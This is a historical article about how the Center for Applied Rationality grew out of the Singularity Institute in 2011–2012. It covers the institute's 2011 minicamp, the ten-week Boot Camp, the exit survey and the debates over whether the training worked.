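# The founding of the Center for Applied Rationality, 2011–2012

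## Why an AI-risk charity began to teach reasoning

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Andrew Critch writes that he founded it between 2011 and 2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. The work began inside the Singularity Institute, an older charity focused on the danger of advanced artificial intelligence. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the new organisation was called "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when the institute announced its present name.

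### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, wrote in the plan's opening letter that machines surpass people in new fields every year. Once they surpass people at designing AI, he argued, they will be able to improve their own intelligence repeatedly. This "intelligence explosion" could quickly produce agents far more intelligent than any human.

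Vassar expected great benefits if those agents had stable and beneficial goals. The institute feared that they would not, and it treated this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. It used the term Friendly AI for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. One of its main research questions was how a system could keep the same overall goal while repeatedly rewriting its own source code.

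Few people worked on this. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and other members of the institute in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) list four full-time employees, with salaries from about $36,000 (Salamon) to about $80,000 (Yudkowsky). A handful of researchers and guests worked for room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The institute spent roughly $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. These figures were estimates given in conversation.

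The institute's audience was much larger than its staff. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, attracted about 1,000 people. LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning that Yudkowsky started in March 2009, had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month by August 2011.

### Biases and two kinds of rationality

At first, Yudkowsky filled the new blog with the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that he had been writing since 2006. Many of them are about cognitive biases, errors that people make in a consistent direction. One example is the planning fallacy. Someone with a report to write might allow three evenings and need eight, because they imagined the work without the interruptions and complications that nearly always come. *Rationality*, a collection of summaries of the essays, claims that results are routinely worse than the worst case people had imagined.

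Writers on LessWrong used "rationality" for two skills. Epistemic rationality is skill at forming accurate beliefs, such as a correct estimate of when a report will be ready. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals, such as starting the report in time. A person may show the first skill without the second, for example by knowing that the report takes eight evenings but starting it on the last one.

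Yudkowsky explained what this had to do with AI in a series of essays from March and April 2009, which he later summarised in *The Craft and the Community*. He argued that some causes are hard to appreciate without reasoning a little better than people usually do, and that his own was an extreme case. After years of getting bogged down, he had turned to "creating rationalists". He expected other causes to benefit too, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, and he asked their supporters to accept that no cause would keep all the rationalists it produced.

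### The martial art of rationality

Yudkowsky had first compared reasoning to a martial art in 2006, in his post "The Martial Art of Rationality". The LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* lists the post first for that year and summarizes it as arguing that rationality is a technique people have to train. He returned to the idea on 13 March 2009 in *A Sense That More Is Possible*, where he asked why there were martial arts schools but no schools for thinking.

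Yudkowsky began with a common complaint that people known for being rational seem no happier than anyone else. He agreed, but argued that such people had not progressed far in rationality. He thought even those who could derive Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, had mastered only the basics. He admired a few psychologists, including Robyn Dawes and Leda Cosmides, but doubted that their command of rationality matched the mathematician John Conway's command of mathematics. He applied the same criticism to himself.

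He suspected that the root of the problem was that everyone had improvised. Rationalists had assembled their skills alone, with less systematic training than a first-dan black belt gets. He credited Daniel Burfoot with the point that where hardly anybody trains, intelligence is the main difference between good reasoners and bad ones, which would explain why intelligence seemed to matter so much.

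Yudkowsky thought martial arts had escaped this condition because some people long ago wanted to fight far better than they did and were willing to work at it. They shared techniques, practised them and turned them into a system. They could also check their progress, since a fighter knows when a blow has landed and the schools met in contests with clear winners. He thought that rationality lacked this ambition above all, that it also lacked a way to check progress, and that the people it attracted had trouble working in groups.

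### How to test a school of reasoning

Yudkowsky called one of these gaps, the difficulty of telling successful training from failure, the "blocking obstacle". Psychologists did run experiments on correcting particular biases, but as he described them, the students practised for an hour and took a test two weeks later. A serious programme, he thought, would put half of its applicants through one version of a three-month summer course and half through another, and survey them all five years later.

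Two days afterwards, in *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, he sorted possible tests by what they were good for.

- **Reputational** tests set a teacher or school against the real world. A martial-arts master can fight the masters of other schools; a school of rationality might run a hedge fund. Success shows that the teacher is not a fraud, but it does not isolate which part of the teaching was responsible.
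- **Experimental** tests are measurements that researchers can take on each of a hundred students, assigned at random to different teaching methods. The measurements may be crude. Asking people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10 gives noisy answers, yet the averages turned out to be useful.
- **Organisational** tests have to judge one person or a small group, and to do so even when people have a reason to cheat. Noise is a serious defect here, because there is no large sample to average it away.

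When discussing the last level, Yudkowsky noted that a college that both teaches its students and awards their degrees has an incentive not to fail them. He thought it obvious that some other body should examine them.

He had no finished test to propose at any level, and he asked his readers for ideas, including stupid ones. One reader suggested that respected members of the community should occasionally make false but persuasive statements, with points for whoever caught them. Another pointed out that people who know they are being tested show how rational they can be when they try, which may differ from how they behave the rest of the time. A clever test does not remove this problem, and it is worse on a residential course, where the students live with the teachers and know what the teachers hope to see.

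### Schools that never test themselves

Yudkowsky's main example of what happens without testing was psychotherapy. In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, he cited Dawes's book *House of Cards* for the claim that patients in therapy improve faster than people who do nothing, but that talking to a randomly chosen professor from another field works equally well. He also cited it for the claim that no school of therapy outperforms another and that years of experience don't make therapists discernibly better. Yudkowsky inferred that therapists had won prestige by founding their own schools and relying on charisma and a good story. He concluded that anyone building an organised practice needs a control group, an experimental group and statistics.

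The account of psychotherapy relies heavily on one book. Yudkowsky noted that the field might have improved since Dawes wrote it, and that he had heard of better evidence for cognitive-behavioural therapy. Those details do not affect his point about incentives, which is that a founder whose methods nobody can check gains more from recruiting students than from running trials.

A second warning came from Gillian Russell's essay on "epistemic viciousness" in martial-arts schools, which used "vicious" in the old sense of having vices. At eleven she had believed her instructor's promise that after three years of devotedly punching the air she could kill a bull with one blow. Yudkowsky's *Epistemic Viciousness* lists the conditions she blamed for such beliefs. Students treat the dojo and its teacher as sacred. They have to trust the teacher, because nobody can learn the art from a book, and they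 defer to famous masters of the past. After twenty years of practising a special move, they have a strong motive to dismiss evidence against it. Above all, they lack data, a condition Russell called data poverty. They seldom use a technique in a real fight, so they cannot find out whether it works or which way of practising it is better. Russell considered data poverty respectable in itself, since theoretical physicists live with it too, but she thought it a vice to believe whatever one is told regardless.

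Yudkowsky wrote that every one of these dangers would carry over to a "rationality dojo", and he asked what anyone could do about it. This view may be too pessimistic. *Epistemic Viciousness* (Chinese Martial Studies, 2020) replied to Russell that most students, however deferential, can readily name the five stupidest things they have heard in their school. But that is an impression from interviews, and spotting a foolish remark is easier than discovering that the whole method fails. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the imagery of Eastern martial arts suits a person who wants to be considered a guru, which was the opposite of Yudkowsky's stated aim.

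### Objections about the will

The objection most relevant to what a course should contain came from a reader who replied to *A Sense That More Is Possible*, doubting that poor reasoning was what held people back. The reader argued that even a stupid person can think of fifty ways to improve his life, such as quitting smoking or studying harder, and that most would work if he carried them out. The reader blamed akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best, and said that more brainpower does not cure it. Another reader described a month's worth of simple work that made him feel physically sick whenever he approached it.

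Yudkowsky largely agreed. He compared what he taught to punching and overcoming akrasia to kicking, an art he had neither created nor learned. Another commenter wanted to bring in more people from business and sales, whose instinct was to try things and look for quick results. In his summary of the 2009 series, Yudkowsky also described his work as mainly epistemic and listed akrasia, group coordination, teaching and testing among the parts still to be developed. Anyone who set out to teach a course in instrumental rationality would therefore have to find much of the material outside the Sequences.

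He was also cautious about how soon training might help. The mathematical results that support using probability theory and decision theory apply to perfect reasoners. No theorem guarantees that a flawed reasoner will do better with each small step toward the ideal. Yudkowsky believed, from what he called limited experience, that large gains came eventually, but a short course might end before they appeared. He ended the series in April 2009 by leaving the rest of the work to his readers.

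### The Visiting Fellows Program

The institute first lived and worked with those readers that June, when fifteen LessWrong users began a summer together in a large house in Santa Clara, California. They were there to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk, not to learn rationality. One was a physics graduate student who had met Salamon at a LessWrong gathering. According to the online journal xuenay, Salamon argued that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions for certain. The student took a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

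In December 2009 the institute (SIAI) began taking visiting fellows year-round. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) asked for capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk. Projects included research on decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, improvements to the LessWrong wiki and a website for forecasting technology. The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare. A second call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), offered stays of one week to three months for learning, teaching and collaborating.

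Good reasoning was both a qualification for the program and one of its hoped-for effects. When an eighteen-year-old who had left high school asked how to become useful to the institute, Salamon put work on rationality first, ahead of mathematics or programming. She said that helping with existential risk takes an unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly in confusing and emotional matters, and then to act on the conclusion. She added that a bad thinker could do harm by acting on such remote conclusions.

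Participants praised the program. A software developer from Sweden, who spent five weeks of holiday there in 2009, called the others the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met. Another guest felt that he now understood AI risk instead of guessing at it. Salamon wrote that working with this group had felt like learning to think. This praise appeared in or beneath recruitment notices and came mostly from people who had stayed in touch. Nobody had measured the guests' reasoning before or after. The research also went more slowly than the institute had planned, and many of the papers came out only after long delays.

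The staff said little about what they had learned from the program. In March 2011 Murray wrote in *Rationality Boot Camp* that they had "learned a lot" from running it, but named no lesson. A month later *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011) cited the program as evidence that such ventures "can be fruitful". The staff had at least learned that capable strangers would come to California to live with them for weeks at a time, and that the institute could afford to host them. Murray, who was running the program by early 2011, told Karnofsky that it cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations.

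Karnofsky was not convinced that the institute had the right people. He accepted many of its premises, including the danger from AI, but said his view depended on whether its members really had rare insight and "general rationality". If they did, he expected them to achieve things that would impress outsiders, and he saw few such achievements. This was in effect the reputational test that Yudkowsky had described two years earlier, and the institute's representatives conceded that they still had to prove themselves. In a comment on the notes, Murray added that the Fellows program in its current form would close at the end of March and that the next program would be about rationality.

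## The free one-week minicamp of May and June 2011

The program Murray had in mind was a ten-week Boot Camp for the summer of 2011. The house that the Singularity Institute rented for it came with a free week at the beginning. Commenters on LessWrong had asked for something shorter than ten weeks, so Salamon and her colleagues used the free week to hold the first minicamp in addition to the Boot Camp.

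The minicamp ran from Saturday 28 May to Saturday 4 June 2011 in Berkeley. Participants got free tuition, meals and a bed in a shared room, and most paid for their own travel. The institute hoped some would go on to help reduce existential risk. Salamon announced the camp only about a month ahead, which was too late for some readers with jobs. One of them asked for six months' notice next time. Another thought the choice between one week and ten weeks was poorly planned, and that three weeks would have suited people with careers.

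### Teachers and participants

Salamon taught the camp with Luke Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. Muehlhauser, a visiting fellow who wrote about psychological research for LessWrong, led the social sessions and did much of the organising. Salamon later said the camp could not have happened without him. Critch, then a doctoral student, taught a few sessions at the start and attended others as a participant. Yudkowsky visited, but one participant recalled him saying he had almost no part in the camp.

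The application form took as little as ten minutes, and the staff interviewed the applicants who interested them. They received 112 applications for just over 20 places. Salamon later gave the number of places as 25, which would mean about 22 per cent of applicants got in. She expected participants to have read at least twenty posts from the Sequences, and she preferred people who had never stayed with the institute.

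The staff considered choosing at random among suitable applicants, but decided to take the people they most wanted. Salamon said younger applicants were less likely to get in because they had fewer accomplishments to show. One participant recalled Muehlhauser saying that the staff had also looked for fairly extroverted people. A group selected this way would probably have done well over the following year without the camp, so it is hard to tell how much the camp contributed to its later successes.

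### The timetable

Salamon announced two three-hour sessions a day. Over eight days, that makes sixteen sessions, or 48 hours of teaching.

| Subject | Sessions | Hours | Share of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 8 | 24 | 50% |
| Social effectiveness | 5 | 15 | 31% |
| Existential risk | 3 | 9 | 19% |

These figures describe the plan. The staff were still working out the details when they published it, and they changed parts of the course during the week.

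In the rationality sessions, participants were to write out their goals, map their strengths and weaknesses, and practise techniques such as the Fermi calculation, a rough estimate built from several simpler guesses. For example, a commuter can estimate yearly travel time by multiplying the minutes per trip by the number of trips. Another session dealt with fungibility, the fact that one resource can often replace another. Someone who spends an hour driving across town to save ten dollars might do better working for that hour and paying the higher price.

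Many participants liked an exercise on the value of information, according to Salamon's notice for the following year's camps, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), and the discussion beneath it. The value of information is how much it is worth to find something out before making a choice. Participants learned to calculate it and practised considering a thing's cost, duration and frequency. An hour spent comparing routes to work may be more useful than an hour spent choosing a restaurant for one meal, because the better route can be used twice a day for years.

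Salamon also had a simplified version of Bayes's theorem, made up of three questions about any claim. What would the world look like if the claim were true? What would it look like if the claim were false? What does it actually look like? The answers show which way the evidence points and roughly how strongly, but they leave out how probable the claim was to begin with, which the full theorem requires.

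The **social effectiveness** sessions covered body language, clothes, social courage and why a rational person should care about them. Muehlhauser planned trips to clothing shops, and some business skills training for people who already dressed and carried themselves well. He promised not to repeat the popular claim that words carry only 7 per cent of what a speaker communicates, which rests on a misreading of two studies from 1967. Little of this instrumental material came from the Sequences.

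The sessions on existential risk covered AI, other dangers, large-scale strategies for reducing them and what people could do immediately. Salamon planned to split the group by how much they already knew, both for this subject and for probability. One participant, who had followed Yudkowsky's work for years, thought the camp covered AI almost too lightly. He said that many of the others were sceptical about existential risk, and that he had looked for signs of cheerleading and found none.

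Outside the sessions, participants shared meals, played football and poker, and sang karaoke. They could also book individual meetings about their careers, starting a local LessWrong group, or research on existential risk.

### The exit survey

On the last day, the participants filled in an anonymous survey. They were asked to be honest and told that accurate answers would help the staff more than positive ones. They answered each question with a rating from zero to ten.

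| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Are you more motivated to gain social skills? | 8 | 7.7 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
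| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Will your life go significantly differently because you came? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |

The answer about the future course of people's lives surprised Salamon most, because she had expected a lower figure. Participants rated their enjoyment highest, their new motivation lower and what they had learned lowest. The gap between motivation and skill was widest for emotions and dispositions, where the mean for motivation was two points higher.

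The survey is good evidence that people liked the camp. The median rating for being glad they came was 10, so at least half of those who answered gave the top mark, and because the survey was anonymous, they had little reason to flatter the staff. It is much weaker evidence that anybody reasoned better. People had to judge their own reasoning with the same faculties the course was supposed to correct, and the staff had no test scores to compare with the ratings. The scale also started at zero, so anyone whose judgement had become worse, perhaps through overconfidence, could not report it.

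The participants answered the survey at the end of an intense week among new friends, before they had tried the techniques at home, so they could only guess at the week's effect on the course of their lives. The survey also had no comparison group, such as people who had spent the week at an ordinary summer school.

One reader of *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* objected that ratings from zero to ten have a median of about 7 for almost anything. If that is right, the rating of 10 for being glad to have come is unusual, but we can learn almost nothing from the rating of 7 for epistemic rationality. The reader offered no data, but one of the organisers replied that they had noticed something similar at later test sessions, where ratings hardly changed however much people seemed to enjoy themselves.

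### The argument over "success"

Muehlhauser announced on the institute's blog that the exit survey showed the camp had been "a smashing success". A LessWrong reader asked several times for evidence, and suggested that the staff publish test scores from before and after the camp, or at least a list of projects participants had started. When Salamon posted most of the survey figures that summer, she explained that by success she meant something like a successful party or conference. She did not claim that the camp had "created new uber-rationalists".

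Critch thought readers were asking for too much. In *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)*, he admitted that he had no hard data but argued that people could still weigh the evidence they had. Participants had written glowing signed testimonials. One compared the week to two years of college, and another called it the most powerful change he had ever made in himself. Critch asked whether such statements were more likely if the camp had succeeded or if it had failed.

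A commenter replied that the word "success" covered two claims. The first was that people had enjoyed a well-run camp and left enthusiastic, which the testimonials established. The second was that the camp had lasting effects on measurable things, such as how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, or how their lives went. The testimonials were weak evidence for this claim, because almost every self-help course, including many that do not work, gets testimonials.

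If one camp in five has lasting effects, and 95 per cent of those camps and 85 per cent of the others receive glowing reviews, then glowing reviews raise the probability that a camp has lasting effects from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Critch answered that he did mean lasting effects. He had gone to about three workshops a year for ten years, and to Christian camps, and had noticed a larger change in his motivation and work after the minicamp than after most of the others. That is better evidence than a testimonial from someone who had nothing to compare it with, although Critch had taught at the minicamp and was not neutral. He also conceded that the testimonials were probably biased towards optimism, since not everyone had chosen to write one.

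The staff planned to measure the camp's lasting effects. The participants and a comparison group had filled in a long anonymous survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and Salamon intended to repeat it a year after the camp. The comparison group consisted of applicants who had passed the first screening but not the last. A commenter pointed out that differences between admitted and rejected applicants could easily outweigh the effect of one week's training. Salamon agreed that this was a weakness. She had noted which rejected applicants came closest to getting in, so that she could check whether they fared more like the participants or the other rejected applicants. In spring 2012, almost a year after the camp, nobody had yet taken on the follow-up.

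Muehlhauser also planned a smaller test of the fashion lessons. Several participants had sent him photographs of themselves from before and after the camp, and he intended to ask strangers in the street which look they preferred. The strangers would not know which photographs were taken after the camp, so the test was close to the experimental kind that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2009, but it could only show whether participants dressed better.

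### Complaints and later accounts

Salamon published the participants' criticisms in a spreadsheet in 2012, after a reader of *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* wrote that a product without any bad reviews looked suspicious and asked whether the camp had received some. She had at first treated the surveys as confidential, but when she reread the answers to the question about what had not worked well, she found nothing personal in them. One reader found the answers useful and thought the faults did not look hard to fix.

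Several participants added criticisms in the same discussion. Two called the camp disorganised. One of them blamed the teachers for revising the second half of the course as they went along, and the other joked that knowing about the planning fallacy does not make people immune to it. A third saw the same improvisation as a strength. One participant thought there was too much material and too little practice, and another stopped absorbing new ideas as the week went on.

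Two people singled out an exercise about rationalising, the habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one has already reached. Players had to argue for an answer they were given, so that they would learn to recognise what rationalising feels like. One player said it felt like a game and nothing like real rationalising.

One participant made a more serious complaint about the rationality sessions, which took up half the timetable. He wrote that they had always seemed right, but that he was still working out how to turn what he knew into good decisions. The social training had helped him immediately, and strangers now smiled at him in the street, but he doubted that a rationality organisation should specialise in it. He valued the other participants more than any of the lessons, and some of them still held regular calls to help each other keep improving.

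Putting trusting people together for a week carried a risk. One participant received investment advice from someone else at the camp and came "unsettlingly close" to not looking for evidence against it. Russell had described students who defer to their teacher, but this participant was inclined to defer to a fellow student because the group had seemed impressive over the previous few days.

Accounts of the minicamp's effects were mostly favourable. Critch reported that he had increased his research from about five hours a day to ten. Another participant, who kept in touch with almost everyone who had attended, reported a dramatic effect on some, a noticeable benefit for nearly all and harm to nobody. He knew more about the group than anyone else who wrote about it, but he relied on friendly conversations and was urging readers to apply for the next camp.

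A game developer at Valve gave the fullest account, almost a year after the camp. He said he dressed better and felt more relaxed among strangers. At work, he tried to drop his own failed ideas sooner, and he had helped to introduce meetings where colleagues made predictions before launching a new feature. He had also practised the guitar for 415 hours, using methods from the camp to make himself enjoy it. He had once suspected that the institute was a little like a religion, but now thought that it did good and had the right leaders. He admitted that many of his actions still did not match his beliefs. Other people could check some of these changes, such as the prediction meetings. The camp's part in them is harder to judge, because he had taken up the guitar shortly before he went and might have practised hard anyway.

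## The ten-week Boot Camp of summer 2011

Murray announced the Boot Camp on 22 March 2011, a month before Salamon announced the minicamp. In the LessWrong post *Rationality Boot Camp*, he promised ten weeks of activities, from the first week of June to mid-August, to teach mental skills. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures, do exercises and keep fit together. The institute would pay for their rooms, food and flights. Murray wanted to start building the course that universities would offer if they really wanted to teach people how to think. In a comment on another post, *Rationality, Singularity, Method, and the Mainstream*, he wrote that he also hoped to find people who cared about improving the world.

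Some of the plan was close to the Sequences, such as practice in betting at the right odds and in learning from what other people know, but much of it was not. Participants would meditate to improve their concentration. They would build social courage through rejection therapy, which means making requests they expected people to refuse. They would learn to draw, both to notice details they usually missed and to see that they could acquire a seemingly mysterious talent. At the end, some of the group would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, to practise survival skills there.

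Murray also promised A/B tests, in which some participants do one version of an exercise and the rest another. He hoped to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training" by tracking the results. Yudkowsky had asked for this experimental kind of test in 2009.

### Objections before the camp

A LessWrong user called Vaniver wished the project well but doubted that it would succeed. American army recruits also train for ten weeks, eleven hours a day and six days a week, for a total of 660 hours. A college course has about 42 hours of classes, so a Boot Camp on the army's timetable would have to fill the time of nearly sixteen courses. Vaniver could see how an army fills those hours with physical drill, but not how anyone would fill them with mental exercises. Although the camp was free, participants on that timetable would give up the $5,280 they could have earned in 660 hours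 at California's minimum wage.

Vaniver advised the institute to try a one-week program first, because complex systems that work usually grow out of simple ones that work. Short camps would expose the practical problems, and people with jobs could attend them. The staff could also teach the same skill differently at two camps and compare the results, for example by teaching drawing for an hour a day at one and in a few long sessions at the other. The institute did hold a one-week camp first, but it ended on Saturday 4 June and the Boot Camp's sessions began the following Wednesday, which left little time to apply any lessons.

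Several readers said they would have loved to come but had jobs or families, and one was getting married in July. Murray confirmed the camp would be "definitely all-consuming". One commenter, whose friend had found the visiting fellows impractical, suspected this was because so many of them were unemployed. The commenter had met a few practical fellows in the summer program and thought they might have been the students. A ten-week camp was likely to attract both students and unemployed people.

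Commenters also argued about the military name. Vaniver asked whether shared suffering was one of the aims, since armies use it to bind recruits together, and suggested novice monks as a better model. Another commenter quoted a description of military training as conditioning that encourages recruits to submerge their individuality. A former visiting fellow replied that the name referred only to organisation, discipline and intensity. The fellow said that the staff did not intend to cause suffering, but that hard projects often involve fear and frustration, and participants should learn not to give up because of them.

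One reader asked whether participants could refuse an exercise. Murray had not decided, but he was considering telling serious candidates about the activities in advance and giving each of them a fixed number of "outs", which they could use to skip one activity each. A commenter asked what the institute would gain by fixing the number beforehand. The scheme would also leave anyone who had used their last "out" with no right to refuse. Another reader asked how the staff would recognise that someone had had too much, when the program assumed that people are too cautious with themselves.

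The promised tests also worried people. One commenter compared them with the mathematics tests in American schools, which give students tidy problems and so cannot measure whether those students would recognise a mathematical problem in real life. Similarly, an exercise might raise scores on a rationality test without improving anything the institute cared about.

Another commenter pointed out that there would be few students to compare. The camp ended up with about eleven participants. If the staff had randomly split eleven people into groups of five and six and given them an IQ test, chance alone would typically have made the groups' average scores differ by about 7 points. An exercise would need a very large effect to be distinguishable from such random differences.

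### What the camp taught

Before the camp opened, Salamon, Murray, Critch and others met to list skills they might teach. *Teachable Rationality Skills* records that they had divided some into mental steps lasting about five seconds, but had not yet written the exercises.

One idea concerned sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that a person cannot recover. A student one year into a four-year doctorate would imagine having paid a penny for the option of finishing a doctorate in three years, and ask whether they would use it. A reader objected that people treat price as a sign of value, so the penny might make the doctorate seem worthless.

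Lincoln Quirk, a participant, later wrote that the camp had three to six hours of sessions a day. He grouped the sessions into five subjects.

| Subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Basic rationality | Cognitive biases, Bayes's theorem, microeconomics, five-second skills |
| Social effectiveness | Fashion, rejection therapy, persuasion |
| Emotions | Cognitive behavioural therapy, Internal Family Systems, nonviolent communication |
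| "Brain contortions" | Memory, meditation, drawing, conversations with Michael Vassar |
| Long-term effectiveness | Business, planning, high-impact philanthropy |

Over the sixty days Murray had planned, this comes to 180 to 360 hours, roughly a quarter to a half of Vaniver's estimate. Quirk also valued the time outside the sessions, when people he considered great rationalists lived together and talked.

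### The first three days

Another participant, John Faben, started a blog about the camp. He had read all of LessWrong and was living in a house with ten other people from the camp. His first session was on Wednesday 8 June, although Rice's timeline dates the camp from mid-June. *The first four days* (2011) covers the sessions from that Wednesday to Friday.

The camp began with meditation, which the group was to practise for half an hour every day. Murray talked for about an hour and then led five exercises. Participants first paid attention to their breathing, and then noted whether each breath was going in or out. They then noticed and labelled their physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. Faben found thoughts and emotions by far the hardest.

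On Thursday, Salamon taught the "updating game", using cards from a trivia game. One question was what year a woman first orbited the Earth. Each player guessed privately. The players then shared their guesses and reasons, guessed again and looked up the answer. A player might begin with 1975, hear a good argument for the early 1960s and move only to 1972. The answer is 1963, so that player gave the argument too little weight.

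Faben noticed that he was revising his guesses too little, and thought that others revised theirs too much. He also suspected that he changed his mind partly because the game required it. The group kept no proper records, which he considered a mistake. It would have taken almost no effort to record each player's two guesses and the correct answer for every question, and the staff could then have seen who revised too little and whether they got better over the summer.

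In a second game, pairs of players argued heatedly for their own guesses, to learn what rationalising feels like. Faben and his partner couldn't do it, because neither could pretend to care about a fact they could look up in seconds. A minicamp participant had also found that such an exercise felt nothing like real rationalising. Salamon replied that the game had another purpose, which was to practise changing one's mind after arguing for a position. Faben later caught himself rationalising about other subjects, and thought that hearing the idea explained might have helped.

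For rejection therapy, Faben asked several people to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. He had little trouble doing so, although in ordinary life he often left shops without buying what he wanted because he did not like to bother the shopkeeper. This suggests that the game did not provoke the fear it was supposed to reduce. Faben also disliked that some participants had asked strangers in Berkeley for money, since he did not want strangers to ask him for it.

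A reader of Murray's announcement had made a better case for the exercise, reporting that when they tried something similar, people agreed surprisingly often, sometimes enthusiastically. The reader recommended asking only for things one actually wants, which would have ruled out most of what Faben did.

On Friday, Muehlhauser had people stare into each other's eyes for fifteen minutes, an exercise that came from Scientology. Faben looked away five times and did not see the point of the exercise. Muehlhauser replied on the blog that people who are comfortable with eye contact can use it when it helps, such as when listening to someone.

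Faben expected to enjoy the camp and to benefit from living there, but not to learn much from the lessons. Salamon advised him to try each exercise wholeheartedly and judge it afterwards, because people who keep wondering whether a course is silly find it hard to change how they think. She added that if the camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it. This is sensible advice for a student, but it makes the teaching harder to evaluate, because when an exercise fails, the teacher can always suspect that the student did not try hard enough.

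### Charts, green skies and memory

Faben followed her advice in the second week, which he expected to spend on "mind charting". As he explains in *Mind Charting* (2011), he picked something he did, wrote down why he did it, asked why he wanted that, and continued until he reached a final goal. Someone might go running to stay healthy, and want to stay healthy to live longer. Doing this for many actions would give him a diagram of how his actions, beliefs and goals were connected.

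The exercise came with a psychological theory called Connection Theory. According to the theory, people always act in the way they believe will permanently secure everything they value for its own sake, and they form the most elegant set of beliefs that still lets them expect success. People who despair of ever getting something they value are an obvious problem for the theory. Faben found it entirely unconvincing, and his doubts distracted him from the exercise. On Tuesday he marked a piece of paper each time he wanted to argue with the theory, and he had 25 marks by the time he wrote that day's post. This helped, and he made good progress on his chart.

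That afternoon, Yudkowsky tried out exercises for a book he was writing. According to *Mind Charting II & Eliezer's Exercises* (2011), participants had thirty seconds to devise an airtight argument that the sky is green. One argued that plants are green and must have evolved to blend in with the sky. If a style of argument can support a conclusion like that, people should be suspicious of it elsewhere.

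Yudkowsky also asked for ways to misuse good techniques. Asking what a belief predicts is normally a useful check, but someone convinced there are secret saboteurs can claim that their belief predicts no evidence of sabotage, then treat the lack of evidence as confirmation.

By Friday 17 June, the group had moved on to memory. *Memory Palaces and Planning* (2011), from the same blog, describes a session that began with everyone trying to memorise a numbered list of twenty items without any special method. They then learned to link each number to a fixed image and to combine that image with the item. The blogger's image for one was ale, so to remember that the first item was an apple, he pictured the apple-faced man from Magritte's painting drinking a huge glass of ale. His image for two was a knee, so if the second item was an antelope, he pictured antelopes growing from his knees.

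At the end, the group took a second test of twenty items. The blogger did not have the scores but thought nobody had remembered fewer than fifteen. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or an easier list, though he was almost certain it was statistically significant. This was much better evidence than a rating of how useful a session felt. However, the session taught a standard memory technique, and remembering lists better does not show that anyone reasons better. The afternoon's planning session had no test. Participants wrote a plan for something they wanted to do soon and improved it with advice from the others.

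Quirk described a later lesson in *internal family systems* (2011). Internal Family Systems is a therapeutic method that treats a person's conflicting drives as separate characters, each with good intentions. He set out the procedure for a habit one regrets:

1. Remember a specific occasion in as much detail as possible.
2. Set aside any disapproval, and try to feel curious about the part of oneself that was responsible.
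3. Imagine that part as a character, and ask what it wants, what it fears and what useful information it provides.
4. Try to reach an agreement with it.

Quirk tried this method with some friends, who reported some success. It worked less well on his own procrastination, and he thought it was better suited to anxiety and other emotional problems. So it did not obviously help with the akrasia that LessWrong readers had complained about in 2009.

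### The missing results

Before the camp, Murray said that the staff would "definitely" write a detailed curriculum and a postmortem for their own use, and that he expected to publish most of both. Neither document seems to have been published, nor do any results from the A/B tests. It is unclear whether the staff ever ran these tests, and the sessions that Faben and Quirk described show no sign that people received different versions of an exercise.

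Muehlhauser wrote that summer that the staff were using data from both camps and some market research to build a curriculum. When readers asked for more about the minicamp, he said that publishing it would take staff time the institute did not have. So little information came out about the Boot Camp that *Rationality Boot [Mini]Camp… night class style?*, written by a reader in September 2011, expressed uncertainty about whether it had taken place.

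| | Minicamp | Boot Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 days | 10 weeks |
| Participants | Just over 20 | About 11 |
| Teaching per day | 6 hours planned | 3 to 6 hours |
| Total teaching | 48 hours planned | 180 to 360 hours |
| Published evidence | Exit survey and testimonials | Participants' blog posts and recollections |

The Boot Camp offered roughly four to seven times as much teaching as the minicamp to about half as many people, though it was no more intense on any given day. The public evidence for it is weaker. The minicamp's exit survey at least covered the whole group, while the known accounts of the Boot Camp come from a few people. The most detailed accounts date from its first ten days, so they cannot show whether the extra weeks helped.

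### Why later camps were short

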